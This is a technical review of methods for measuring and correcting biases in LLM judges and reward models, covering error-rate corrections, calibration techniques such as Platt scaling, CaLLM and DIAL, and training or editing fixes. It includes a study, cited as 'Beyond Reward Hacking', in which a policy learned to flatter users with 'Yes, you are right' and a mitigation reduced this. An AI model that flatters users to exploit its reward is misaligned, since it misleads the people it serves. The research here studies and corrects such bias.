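$$\frac{\theta_A\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta_A)\,\Delta q_0}{J}$$

where $J$ belongs to the borrowed rates. Fiedler shows that PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. If it has to work with labels from another system, and its weight is chosen to remove bias under the assumption of equal error rates, it becomes the Rogan-Gladen formula.

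In Fiedler's test on biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning without the final answers. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 75% of Gemma's, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. On maths questions, the models were practically equal and the judge's error rates for them were more similar, but using the same error rates to correct both scores still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points.

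The remedy is to label a sample from each system. In the example with longer answers, people would accept 50% of the second system's sample and the judge 65%, so prediction-powered inference would subtract the full 15 points. At 200 labels per system, comparing ten systems takes 2,000 labels, and each new system needs another 200. Even with separate labels, comparisons are still unreliable when the judge is weak. On the biology questions, Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates gave an interval for Gemma's lead that ran from −64 to 53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true difference.

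A new version of the same system can need new labels too. Li compared 20 pairs of versions of a coding agent on 250 software issues, using automatic tests in place of human labels. Reusing the judge's error rates from the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Judges were more likely to accept failed patches from more capable agents, presumably because those patches look more convincing. Li recommends checking both versions on the same tasks. With 80 such tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%, so nearly all the information came from the checks.

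Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found the same problem between prompts when using an automatic scorer to detect unsupported claims in answers about things that don't exist. The scorer's overall $F_1$, a combined measure of missed claims and false alarms, was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. Correcting the scores for two prompts with separate error rates, each estimated from 48 answers, gave a difference of 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to 19.7). Checking 300 matched pairs of answers directly gave a difference of 7.0 points (interval 2.1 to 11.8). The reference labels came from another language model, so the study measures disagreement between models, not error against human labels.

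### Feedback on 366 buggy programs

One compromise is to label the outputs of a few systems and use those labels to correct the scores of all the others. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Consensus*, a National University of Singapore study of feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by school students. Fourteen language models wrote the feedback and also judged whether each comment was valid. People labelled the comments from six of the models, and labelling five of those six sets took about 200 person-hours.

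Most judges accepted over 96% of valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. At exactly 96% and 25%, $J$ is 0.21, so two systems whose true scores differ by 10 points would appear to differ by about 2.

Panels of judges helped less than human labels. The worst single judge's estimate of the share of valid comments was off by 17.6 points for one system. A majority vote of all fourteen judges was off by up to 14.8 points, mainly because almost 10% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. After the researchers repaired most of these, the maximum error fell to 4.8 points. Rejecting a comment when at least four judges marked it invalid reduced the maximum error to 2.8 points, but the researchers needed the human labels to find that threshold.

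Their regression applies the first equation of this section to every system and judge at once. It estimates 42 unknowns from 196 observed acceptance rates: a true score for each of the 14 systems and two error rates for each of the 14 judges. The fit must also stay close to the human results for the labelled systems. Without any labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points. One labelled system was enough to match the best panel, and with five labelled systems, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

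The regression's figure is an average over six runs, each with a different system held out, while the panel's 2.8 is its largest error on any of the six. The regression's advantage is therefore probably smaller than the difference between the two figures. The six systems were similar, with 86.5% to 95.4% valid comments. Predicting each system's percentage from the average of the other five, without any judge, would be off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error, but it assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every system. A new system whose invalid comments are unusually convincing would still get too high a score.

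## How can human labels correct individual verdicts?

To correct individual verdicts, researchers use human labels to learn how far to trust the judge's confidence in each case. A corrected average doesn't show which of two answers is better or which verdicts a person should check.

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often people agree. Among pairs where the judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.80, people should prefer the first answer in 80%. Global calibration methods try to achieve this by using the same curve in every case to convert the judge's raw confidence into a corrected one.

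### One curve for all cases

Platt scaling is the usual choice. It applies a straight line to the log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a\,\operatorname{logit}(p) + b$$

Here $p$ is the judge's confidence in the first answer. Logistic regression on the calibration set finds the $a$ and $b$ that best predict people's choices. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.3$, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.76, and 0.55 becomes 0.45, which reverses that verdict. The slope $a$ corrects overconfidence. The shift $b$ removes a constant preference for the first position, as the order term described earlier does, but it is estimated from human labels instead of swapped runs. Temperature scaling is the same formula without $b$, so it changes how confident the judge is but never which answer wins.

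Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw confidence never gets a lower corrected one, so the correction doesn't have to follow a straight line. It sorts the labelled cases by confidence and averages neighbouring results that are in the wrong order. Suppose people prefer the first answer in 70% of cases at a confidence of 0.7 but in only 62% at 0.8. With equal numbers of cases, isotonic regression gives both a corrected value of 0.66. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), which uses isotonic regression and Platt scaling as baselines, notes that isotonic regression can fix errors that Platt scaling can't but has a higher variance.

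Isotonic regression also works for scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three judges graded diagnoses more strictly than a panel of medical experts. The researchers used 330 human scores to fit a separate curve for each judge on each of four criteria, and the judges then agreed much more closely with one another. But the curves raised every score while the maximum stayed at 5, which narrowed the range of scores and made good diagnoses harder to tell apart.

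The same kind of curve can correct a panel's verdicts. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) first combines the votes into one probability, weighting each judge by its record on the calibration set. A judge with 80 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones gets a weight of 1.35. One with 30 right and 70 wrong gets −0.83, so its vote counts for the answer it rejected. Platt scaling and a slightly more flexible curve then correct the result. On four benchmarks, calibrating the whole panel usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate judges. With 174 reward models on RewardBench 2, the average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the best five. A loss of 0.006 corresponds to a probability of 99.4% for the right answer. That is surprisingly high for a benchmark meant to be difficult, so the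 size of the advantage needs confirming elsewhere.

### Why one curve isn't enough

Suppose a judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.80 in each of 1,000 labelled pairs. People prefer the first answer in 800 of them, so a global method leaves 0.80 unchanged. In 400 of the pairs, the first answer is much longer than the second, and people prefer it in only 260 (65%). In the other 600, they prefer it in 540 (90%). The judge's probability is 15 points too high in the first group and 10 points too low in the second, and these errors cancel across the 1,000 pairs. A more flexible curve doesn't help, because its only input is this probability, which is 0.80 in both groups.

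One remedy is to add features to Platt's formula, as Li does:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a\,\operatorname{logit}(p) + \gamma x + b$$

If $x$ is 1 when the first answer is much longer and 0 otherwise, the fit can lower the confidence for those pairs and raise it for the others. People's choices determine the size of this length correction, but the designer still has to list the features. The formula also shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every confidence level, and it adds the effects of length and model family even if they interact.

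### Multicalibration step by step

Multicalibration requires confidence to match people's preferences within many groups at once, and within each confidence band of each group. The groups can overlap. One pair may belong to "the first answer is longer" as well as "the judge's own family wrote the first answer". The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Divide the confidence scale into bands, for example from 0.75 to 0.85.
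2. For every combination of group and band, compare the average confidence with the share of cases in which people prefer the first answer.
3. Choose a combination with a large gap and shift the confidence of its cases by that gap.
4. Check all combinations again, since the shift may have created gaps in groups that overlap with this one. Stop when every gap is below a chosen tolerance.

Suppose the judge's own model family wrote the first answer in 100 of the 400 pairs with a long first answer, and in none of the other 600. People prefer the first answer in half of those 100 pairs and in 70% of the remaining 300. The table shows the confidence at each step of the loop.

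| | Long first answer, own family (100) | Long first answer, other family (300) | All other pairs (600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer the first answer | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Judge's raw confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After correcting "first answer longer" | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| After correcting "first answer not longer" | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| After correcting "own family first" | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
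| After correcting "first answer longer" again | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The length correction has to run twice because its first pass mixed two kinds of pairs. Each shift lowers the mean squared error by the share of cases it affects times the square of the gap. The first shift lowers it by 0.4 × 0.15², or 0.009. Since squared error can't fall below zero, the loop can make only a limited number of large corrections.

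With real data, the gaps are estimates. A preference rate near 65% has a margin of error of about 9 points with 100 labels and 5 points with 400. If the designer adds many small groups, the loop starts to fit random variation in the labels.

Zhu, Xie and Rao studied the same trade-off for panels of up to seven judges in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026). They tested simple ways of combining the judges' outputs against a table with a separate entry for every combination of outputs. For seven judges who each choose between two answers, the table has 128 entries, and each needs labels. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 settings on real data. The table did well on artificial data in which the right answer depended on six judges jointly. Its error there fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once labels covered all the combinations. Splitting cases finely is therefore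 worthwhile only if the judge's errors differ between the parts and there are enough labels to measure each one.

### CaLLM

CaLLM, the method in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, applies multicalibration to pairwise verdicts. The bias in a group is the largest gap in any confidence band. The judge reads each pair once and states its confidence in the first answer. A language model then turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the text. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other, which removes what the answers have in common, and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. A program called MCGrad takes these numbers and the raw confidence, uses decision trees to find groups of pairs where the confidence is off, and corrects the confidence for those groups.

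For groups that nobody named, the result depends on the embeddings, and the paper proves a limit on the bias that remains in a group $g$:

$$\text{bias}_g \le \max_I \frac{\alpha\tau_h + P(I)\,(\lambda_I\varphi_I + \psi_I\chi_I)}{P(g, I)}$$

$I$ is a confidence band, $P(I)$ is the share of all pairs in it, and $P(g, I)$ is the share that are in both the band and the group. The other terms are:

- $\alpha\tau_h$, the gap that the multicalibration procedure still tolerates. $\alpha$ is the tolerance and $\tau_h$ adjusts it for random variation.
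- $\lambda_I$, the part of the judge's error that the embeddings don't reveal, and $\varphi_I$, the part of group membership that they don't reveal.
- $\psi_I$, how badly the groups that the procedure can form match what the embeddings do reveal about $g$, and $\chi_I$, a limit on the visible error that remains.

Because the limit contains products, CaLLM can correct a group even if it can't tell which pairs belong to it, as long as the embeddings reveal the judge's error and $\lambda_I$ is therefore small. The limit is also divided by the group's frequency, so the guarantee is ten times weaker for a group that is a tenth as common. Nobody can calculate the whole limit for real data, since $\lambda_I$ depends on the exact probability that people prefer each answer.

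The paper also proves that the term $\lambda_I\varphi_I$ can't be avoided in general. Suppose all pairs have identical embeddings and the judge always answers 0.50. People prefer the first answer for 60% of the pairs in one half and 40% in the other. The judge is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 10 points in each half, and no method limited to these embeddings can separate the halves.

A designer who suspects a particular bias can give CaLLM the group labels directly, for example whether the first answer is longer. These labels supply information that the embeddings may lack, and using them makes $\varphi_I$ and $\psi_I$ zero, leaving only the tolerance term.

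### When does calibration improve accuracy?

A correction changes accuracy only where it moves the confidence across 0.5 and so reverses a verdict. Write $f_0$ for the raw confidence and $f^*$ for the corrected one. The paper's theorem on accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}(f^*) - \text{Acc}(f_0) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\,|2f^* - 1| \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{verdict reversed}\}\big] - 2\alpha(\tau^{\uparrow} + \tau^{\downarrow})$$

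Suppose CaLLM reverses 10% of the verdicts, and its confidence in the new winner averages 0.65. If that confidence is calibrated, 65% of the new verdicts are right, compared with 35% of the old ones. Overall accuracy then rises by 10% of 30 points, or 3 points. The last term subtracts the errors that imperfect calibration can cause, with separate scales $\tau^{\uparrow}$ and $\tau^{\downarrow}$ for the two directions of reversal.

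The theorem requires calibration among the reversed verdicts, so the procedure must include the judge's original verdict among its groups. The theorem also applies to the population the labels came from, so if people labeled different kinds of questions from those the judge is now given, the 65% may be wrong and the reversals may do harm.

### The comparison with other corrections

The paper tests CaLLM on five datasets, with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. The largest dataset has 73,900 pairs from PKU, a collection of answers to safety-related prompts that people compared for helpfulness. Two sets of user votes have 53,800 and 10,200 pairs. The other two datasets are RewardBench and MT-Bench, which has only 709 pairs without ties. For each dataset, the researchers fitted the corrections on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest, keeping all pairs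 for the same prompt on the same side of the split.

To measure error, they sort the pairs in each group by confidence and keep a running total of the differences between people's choices and the confidence. If the judge is consistently off in some range of confidence, the total drifts away from zero. The reported error is based on the largest drift in any group. The table gives the median reduction in this error relative to the raw judge, calculated from the results for each dataset. PKU has no figures for self-preference.

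| Correction | Use of human labels | Position | Length | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping and averaging | None | 36% | 17% | 27% |
| PORTIA | None | 17% | 22% | 31% |
| CalibraEval | Choosing settings | 31% | 15% | 12% |
| Length control | Choosing settings | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| Temperature scaling | Fitting | 55% | 12% | 37% |
| Platt scaling | Fitting | 57% | 21% | 37% |
| Logistic regression within clusters | Fitting | 65% | 21% | 36% |
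| CaLLM | Fitting | 64% | 60% | 46% |
| CaLLM with named groups | Fitting | 76% | 75% | 51% |

In its main comparison, with the first four methods, CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias. But those methods learned only a few settings from people's choices, while CaLLM fitted its correction to tens of thousands of choices on the larger datasets. The error measure also compares confidence with people's choices, which CaLLM is fitted to match. If people prefer longer answers, successful length control counts as an error.

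Platt scaling is a fairer comparison because it is fitted to the same labels. With two fitted parameters, it reduced the position error by 57%, nearly as much as CaLLM did. Temperature scaling, which can't reverse any verdict, reduced it by 55%. Much of the measured position error must therefore be general overconfidence. The results for the larger set of user votes support this. In that set, the position and self-preference errors are identical to two decimals for the raw judge, at 16.11, and for each of the four methods that weren't fitted to labels. Both errors probably come from the same group of pairs, perhaps the whole test set.

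CaLLM stands out on length. On PKU it cut the length error from 22.5 to 5.6, while Platt scaling only cut it to 18.6. Looking for groups isn't enough by itself, because the logistic regression formed groups by clustering similar comparisons and did no better on length than Platt scaling. The paper suggests that these clusters fail to capture how the two answers differ, whereas CaLLM works on the difference between them. The designer's choice of inputs therefore matters a lot, even when nobody specifies a bias to correct.

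The exceptions are all on the two smallest datasets. On RewardBench, swapping and PORTIA had position errors of 6.1 and 6.2, compared with 6.9 for CaLLM. The raw judge's error was only 7.4, so there was little to correct. For self-preference, length control did best on RewardBench and swapping did best on MT-Bench, though both differences were small relative to the uncertainty.

Naming the groups lowered all 14 errors. CaLLM's position error on RewardBench fell to 4.7, lower than with swapping, and its length error on PKU halved to 2.8. With a different judge, Qwen2.5-7B, naming the groups helped in most cases but left the position error unchanged on PKU and raised it slightly on MT-Bench. The researchers also replaced the judge's own embeddings with those of a much smaller model. This raised the length error on all five datasets, including from 5.6 to 7.4 on PKU. Naming the groups then lowered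 the PKU error to 2.4, which more than made up for the weaker embeddings.

CaLLM raised average accuracy by 4.6 points over the raw judge and by about 3 points over temperature or Platt scaling. Part of the larger gain may come from the evaluation itself. Temperature scaling shouldn't affect accuracy, yet the reported figures are 1 to 2 points higher with it, perhaps because of how the code handles confidences of exactly 0.5.

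The probabilities improved more clearly. A judge that always answers 0.50 has a log loss of 0.69, and on the three large datasets the raw judge did worse, at 0.73 to 0.76. Platt scaling lowered the loss to 0.63 or 0.64, and CaLLM lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.61. For someone who only needs sensible probabilities, Platt scaling's single curve therefore provides most of the benefit on these datasets.

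Each of these experiments fits and tests its correction on the same dataset. The training and test pairs came from the same users, models and kinds of prompts, so the results show how well CaLLM works when the calibration set closely resembles the cases it will judge.

### Combining many judges with few human votes

DIAL, the method from Cai and colleagues that also supplied the order-effect formula, is meant for projects with many judge verdicts and few human ones. It corrects the scores of the language models that wrote the answers. These scores give the probability that one model's answer beats another's, but DIAL doesn't measure whether a particular answer is unusually good or bad.

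It begins by estimating each judge's order effect and removing it, which leaves every judge with a score for every model. In the experiments on real data, DIAL splits judge $k$'s score for model $i$ into two parts:

$$s_{ki} = \gamma_k\,\mu_i + u_k v_i$$

The values $\mu_i$ are the consensus of all judges, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly judge $k$ follows it. The second part describes the main way the judges disagree. DIAL then assumes that people's scores are proportional to the consensus, $s_{\text{human},i} = c\,\mu_i$, and uses the human votes to estimate $c$.

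With 20 models, a Bradley-Terry fit to human votes alone has to estimate 19 numbers, while this version of DIAL needs people for only one. Its predictions vary less, but they are biased if people don't share the judges' consensus. Cai and colleagues calculate both effects. With $N$ models and $n$ human votes, the expected extra log loss in predicting people's choices is approximately

$$\text{human votes alone: } \frac{N-1}{2n} \qquad\qquad \text{DIAL: } \Delta + \frac{1}{2n}$$

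where $\Delta$ is the loss that remains even with the best possible $c$. Suppose $N = 20$ and $\Delta = 0.01$. With 300 votes, the extra loss is 0.032 for human votes alone and 0.012 for DIAL. The two are equal at 900 votes, and beyond that the judges' bias does more harm than their verdicts do good.

A positive $c$ stretches or compresses the scores without changing their order, so in this version human votes affect the probabilities but the judges alone determine the ranking. A good ranking from only a few votes shows that the judges already agreed with people about which models were better.

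The adaptive version lets people change the ranking too. It fits the human votes and the judges' verdicts together, with a weight $\lambda$ on the judges' part. A $\lambda$ of zero ignores the judges, and an infinite $\lambda$ fixes the consensus before the human votes are added. At values in between, human votes can change the consensus. To choose $\lambda$, DIAL estimates how well each setting would predict a human vote left out of the fit.

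Cai and colleagues simulated ten models and four judges. When people shared the consensus, DIAL with a fixed consensus reduced the extra loss by a factor of 8 to 14 at up to 200 human votes. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.75 to 0.98. The researchers then gave each judge errors specific to certain pairs of models. With 800 human votes and at most 6,400 judge verdicts, the fixed consensus did worse than the human votes alone. The adaptive version did better than both, with a $\tau$ of 0.91 to 0.93, against 0.89 for human votes alone.

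Adaptive weighting couldn't fix every mismatch. In another simulation, people's preferences depended partly on the judges' main disagreement, which a fit based on the consensus alone can't represent. Including the disagreement in the prediction raised $\tau$ from 0.83–0.94 to 0.93–0.97. When people did share the consensus, including the disagreement only made the estimates noisier.

On real Chatbot Arena data, 21 judges supplied about 300,000 verdicts on 20 models. Both versions of DIAL ranked the models well with few human votes. With fewer than 800 votes, a fit to human votes alone sometimes had no finite solution, as happens when a model has won or lost all its comparisons. Above 800 votes, DIAL's advantage was small. A simpler method, AtC, ranks the models by human votes and then adjusts the judges' consensus scores to fit that order. Its $\tau$ was within 0.013 of adaptive DIAL's, and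 AtC was measurably better with 3,200 votes. Adaptive weighting added little when judge verdicts were plentiful but helped when they were scarce.

Designers can test the assumption that people share the consensus by checking whether an unrestricted fit to the human votes predicts those votes significantly better than the consensus does. Cai and colleagues ran this test separately for English and non-English prompts. For non-English prompts, the consensus fitted to all the data failed in all 48 random splits where the test could run. A consensus fitted only to non-English verdicts passed in all 48 and predicted people's choices better. Non-English prompts make up only 11% of the data, so a single fit to all prompts can look good overall even when it is misleading for non-English ones.

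## Can a known bias be trained or edited out of the model?

Calibration and length control adjust the output of a judge or reward model without changing the model itself. Developers who can train or modify the model can instead change how it arrives at a score. Training then sets the size of the correction, but the designer still specifies the bias and chooses the examples that demonstrate it.

### Penalties during training

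ODIN, a reward model design from 2024, has two output layers, or heads, instead of the usual one. According to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the heads separate length from content quality, and reinforcement learning uses only the quality head. The design corrects only for length, so any other bias needs a new design and a new training run.

Wang and colleagues wanted a method that works for any feature a designer can measure. For length, they would ideally have a reward model whose score for an answer stays the same when only the answer's length changes, a property they call counterfactual invariance. Training for this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, which they consider very hard to produce. They instead use a weaker condition, that scores be statistically independent of length.

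To enforce it, they sort the answers into groups by length and add a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in length group $m$, and the designer sets the weight $\lambda$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The penalty therefore pushes short, medium and long answers towards the same distribution of scores.

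This is a stricter form of the assumption behind post-hoc calibration, because the whole distribution has to match, not just the average. It can still miss length bias, since a reward model that adds a point to long essays and subtracts one from long summaries could satisfy it.

Wang and colleagues' second version, which they call conditional, applies the penalty separately to the answers people chose and the answers they rejected. Suppose people chose 70% of the long answers and 30% of the short ones, and the reward model gives every chosen answer a 2 and every rejected one a 0. Long answers then average 1.4 and short ones 0.6. The unconditional version penalizes this gap, but the conditional version doesn't, because chosen answers all score the same regardless of length, and so do rejected ones. The conditional version doesn't penalize the gap even if people chose the long answers only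 for their length.

The clearest result concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user or flatter them. Wang and colleagues built training pairs in which the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right" in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer did in the other 20%. They trained a policy against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%, which is surprising because the unconditional version should penalize the phrase more. The user's suggestion in the prompt template is also the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, which is easier than stopping a model from endorsing mistakes.

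For length bias, policies trained with either penalty generally won more comparisons than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a fixed length penalty. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned one concept, such as music. The conditional penalty reduced the measured bias for all three concepts tested, but average accuracy on reviews without the concept fell from 74% to 61%. With two possible answers, 61% is not far above guessing, and a model that guesses has little bias of any kind. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy to 88% but removed less of the bias.

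### Training on biased examples

A designer can also change the training data instead of the network. Zhou and colleagues do this for twelve biases, including length, formatting, an authoritative tone and position. They start from ordinary preference pairs and have GPT-4o write extra rejected answers, each with a subtle error and one conspicuous biasing feature, such as an invented citation. They then use GPT-4o to check that the preferred answer is still better, and remove the 11.9% of examples that fail. For position and similar biases, they rearrange the prompt instead.

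For judges that write out their reasoning, training is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right verdict. For reward models, the preferred answer has to beat all the rejected ones at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde s_i/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the score of the preferred answer, $s^-$ is the score of the original rejected answer, and each $\tilde s_i$ is the score of an added biased answer. The constant $\tau$ controls how much small differences matter. With $\tau = 1$ and no added answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

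The test, JudgeBiasBench, covers the same twelve biases. For style features, a language model rewrites both answers in a pair so that the worse one has the feature and the better one doesn't. The last column below gives the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after such changes.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | Correct verdicts lost |
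|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen judge, with biased examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen reward model, ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen reward model, with biased examples | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama reward model, ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama reward model, with biased examples | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the biased examples in the training data, not the new loss. Training the Qwen reward model on these examples with a standard pairwise loss reduces the lost verdicts to 14.4%, while using the new loss without the examples reduces them only to 30.4%.

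In the middle columns, though, all three corrected models do better on the altered pairs than on the originals, by 5 to 6.5 points. A model that had learned to ignore these features should do about equally well on both. In training, the added style features always came with a wrong answer, so the models may have overcorrected and learned to count a citation or a bold heading against an answer. Another possible explanation is that the benchmark's makers, who filtered the altered pairs with a strong model, kept the easier ones. Pairs in which the better answer has the citation would help distinguish these explanations, but the rewriting never produces them.

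Adding more biased examples doesn't help. The Qwen judge agreed with the labels of RMB, a general benchmark, 60.7% of the time when trained on one biased pair for every four ordinary ones, but only 53.2% of the time when trained on equal numbers. The share of lost verdicts was also slightly worse with equal numbers. Even with the better mixture, all three corrected models scored 2.6 to 4 points lower than their ordinary counterparts on JudgeBench, another general benchmark.

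### A second model that looks for bias

Someone who can reach a judge only through a company's interface can't use any of these methods. For such cases, *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) trains a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. The detector reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, then writes an analysis that ends with "Yes" or "No" on whether the verdict is biased. If it ends with "Yes", the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

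To get training data, Yang and colleagues built matching plain and biased test sets for each of four biases: length, position, emotional tone, and a made-up majority opinion in the prompt. A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right on the plain version and wrong on the biased one. A larger reasoning model explained each case, and the researchers kept the roughly 1,670 explanations that reached the correct label.

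With the eight-billion-parameter detector, the average accuracy of eight judges rose by 37.2 points on the length test, 9.9 on the majority test and 8.5 on emotional tone. The position test measured consistency between the two orders, which rose by 7.2 points. In the length test, however, the right option is a bare number of about two tokens and the wrong one is a worked solution of about 139, so a detector could do very well by learning that short answers are right.

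Yang and colleagues checked for this by training another detector on only the "Yes" and "No" labels, without explanations. It was highly accurate on the original test, but its accuracy fell to zero on a set they built in which the longer answer was always correct. The detector trained on explanations remained accurate on that set. A detector trained on designer-made examples can therefore have a serious flaw that the ordinary test does not reveal.

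The gains were much smaller on two outside benchmarks. In the length tests, the eight-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1% on LLMBar and from 70.5% to 72.6% on JudgeBench. A 14-billion-parameter detector reached 79.2% and 77.3%. Some of the improvement may come from giving the judge a second opinion rather than from removing a bias, since the detector's analysis compares the merits of the two answers. On the original length test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it received only the detector's label, and to 91.2% when it received the full analysis.

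### Editing individual units

Internal corrections change a reward model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before its score, without retraining it. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) correct individual neurons with a method they call CIRM. They chose five features that a program can count: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold phrases, and the share of words that also occur in the question.

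The researchers ran 500 examples from RewardBench through the reward model and recorded how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with each feature. The neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations count as bias neurons. When the model is in use, CIRM replaces each bias neuron's activation with its median from the 500 examples. Both answers in a comparison then have the same values at those neurons, so the neurons can't contribute to the difference in score. The researchers tuned the number of neurons to fix on the same 500 examples, and settled on 1.7% of all neurons in one reward model, GRM, and 0.085% in the other, FsfairX. Most of these neurons are in the early layers.

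RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, has an easy part, where the better answer is also the more elaborately styled one, and a hard part, where the better answer is the plainer one. A reward model without style bias should do about equally well on both.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM, post-hoc calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% |
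| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, post-hoc calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% |

CIRM avoids the losses that calibration causes on the easy part, as Shinoda and colleagues stress, but it leaves nearly all of the bias in place. Calibration almost closes the gap for GRM but badly overshoots for FsfairX.

They also used the corrected reward models to choose training data for two language models. With FsfairX and Llama-3-8B, CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.8% to 39.5%, while post-hoc calibration raised it to 43.1%. The share of training pairs in which the longer answer was preferred was 63% both with and without CIRM, so the small gain didn't come from a weaker preference for length. With GRM, CIRM did lower that share, from 55% to 52%.

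### Projecting out a direction

A bias need not sit in particular neurons. It can also be spread over many of them as a pattern, which corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Fein and colleagues look for such a direction in the last layer, just before the reward head turns the activations into a score. For length they proceed as follows:

1. Collect correct solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and have a language model rewrite each one at greater length with the same final answer.
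2. Run both versions through the reward model and record the last-layer activations at the final token, a long vector $h$ for each solution.
3. Average the vectors of the long versions and those of the short versions, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction $p$, also called a probe.
4. From then on, remove the part of every activation that lies along $p$, before the reward head reads it:

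$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component along $p$ completely. Suppose a long solution measures 3 along $p$ and a short one measures 1, and the reward head adds 0.4 to the score for each unit. The long solution then scores 0.8 higher because of its length. After the projection, both measure 0 along $p$, so this advantage disappears. If the reward head instead subtracts 0.4 per unit, the projection removes the long solution's 0.8 penalty. The designer therefore doesn't need to know whether the model rewards or penalises length.

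This matters because current reward models differ in that respect. In the earlier test on right and wrong solutions, the wrong solution was about as long as the short correct one. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution higher, before and after the projection.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
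| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones in this test. Its 83.7% accuracy came entirely from length, and the projection lowers it to roughly chance. The four newer models can distinguish them, but padding the correct solution lowers their accuracy by 7 to 25 points, which is the overcorrection from curated training data mentioned earlier. The projection recovers most of that loss for three of the four. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement isn't statistically significant. Part of the drop could be justified if padding made some solutions muddled, but a muddled correct solution should still score higher than a wrong one.

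The same procedure works for the bias against hedging. Fein and colleagues contrasted "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". Before the correction, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, the average penalty was close to zero for the four newer models. Skywork-Qwen-8B's preference for the direct wording fell from 99.8% to 69.6% on exam questions it had ranked correctly, and from 98.7% to 49.7% on those it had got wrong. The reward model had some information about its own uncertainty that its general bias against hedging had masked.

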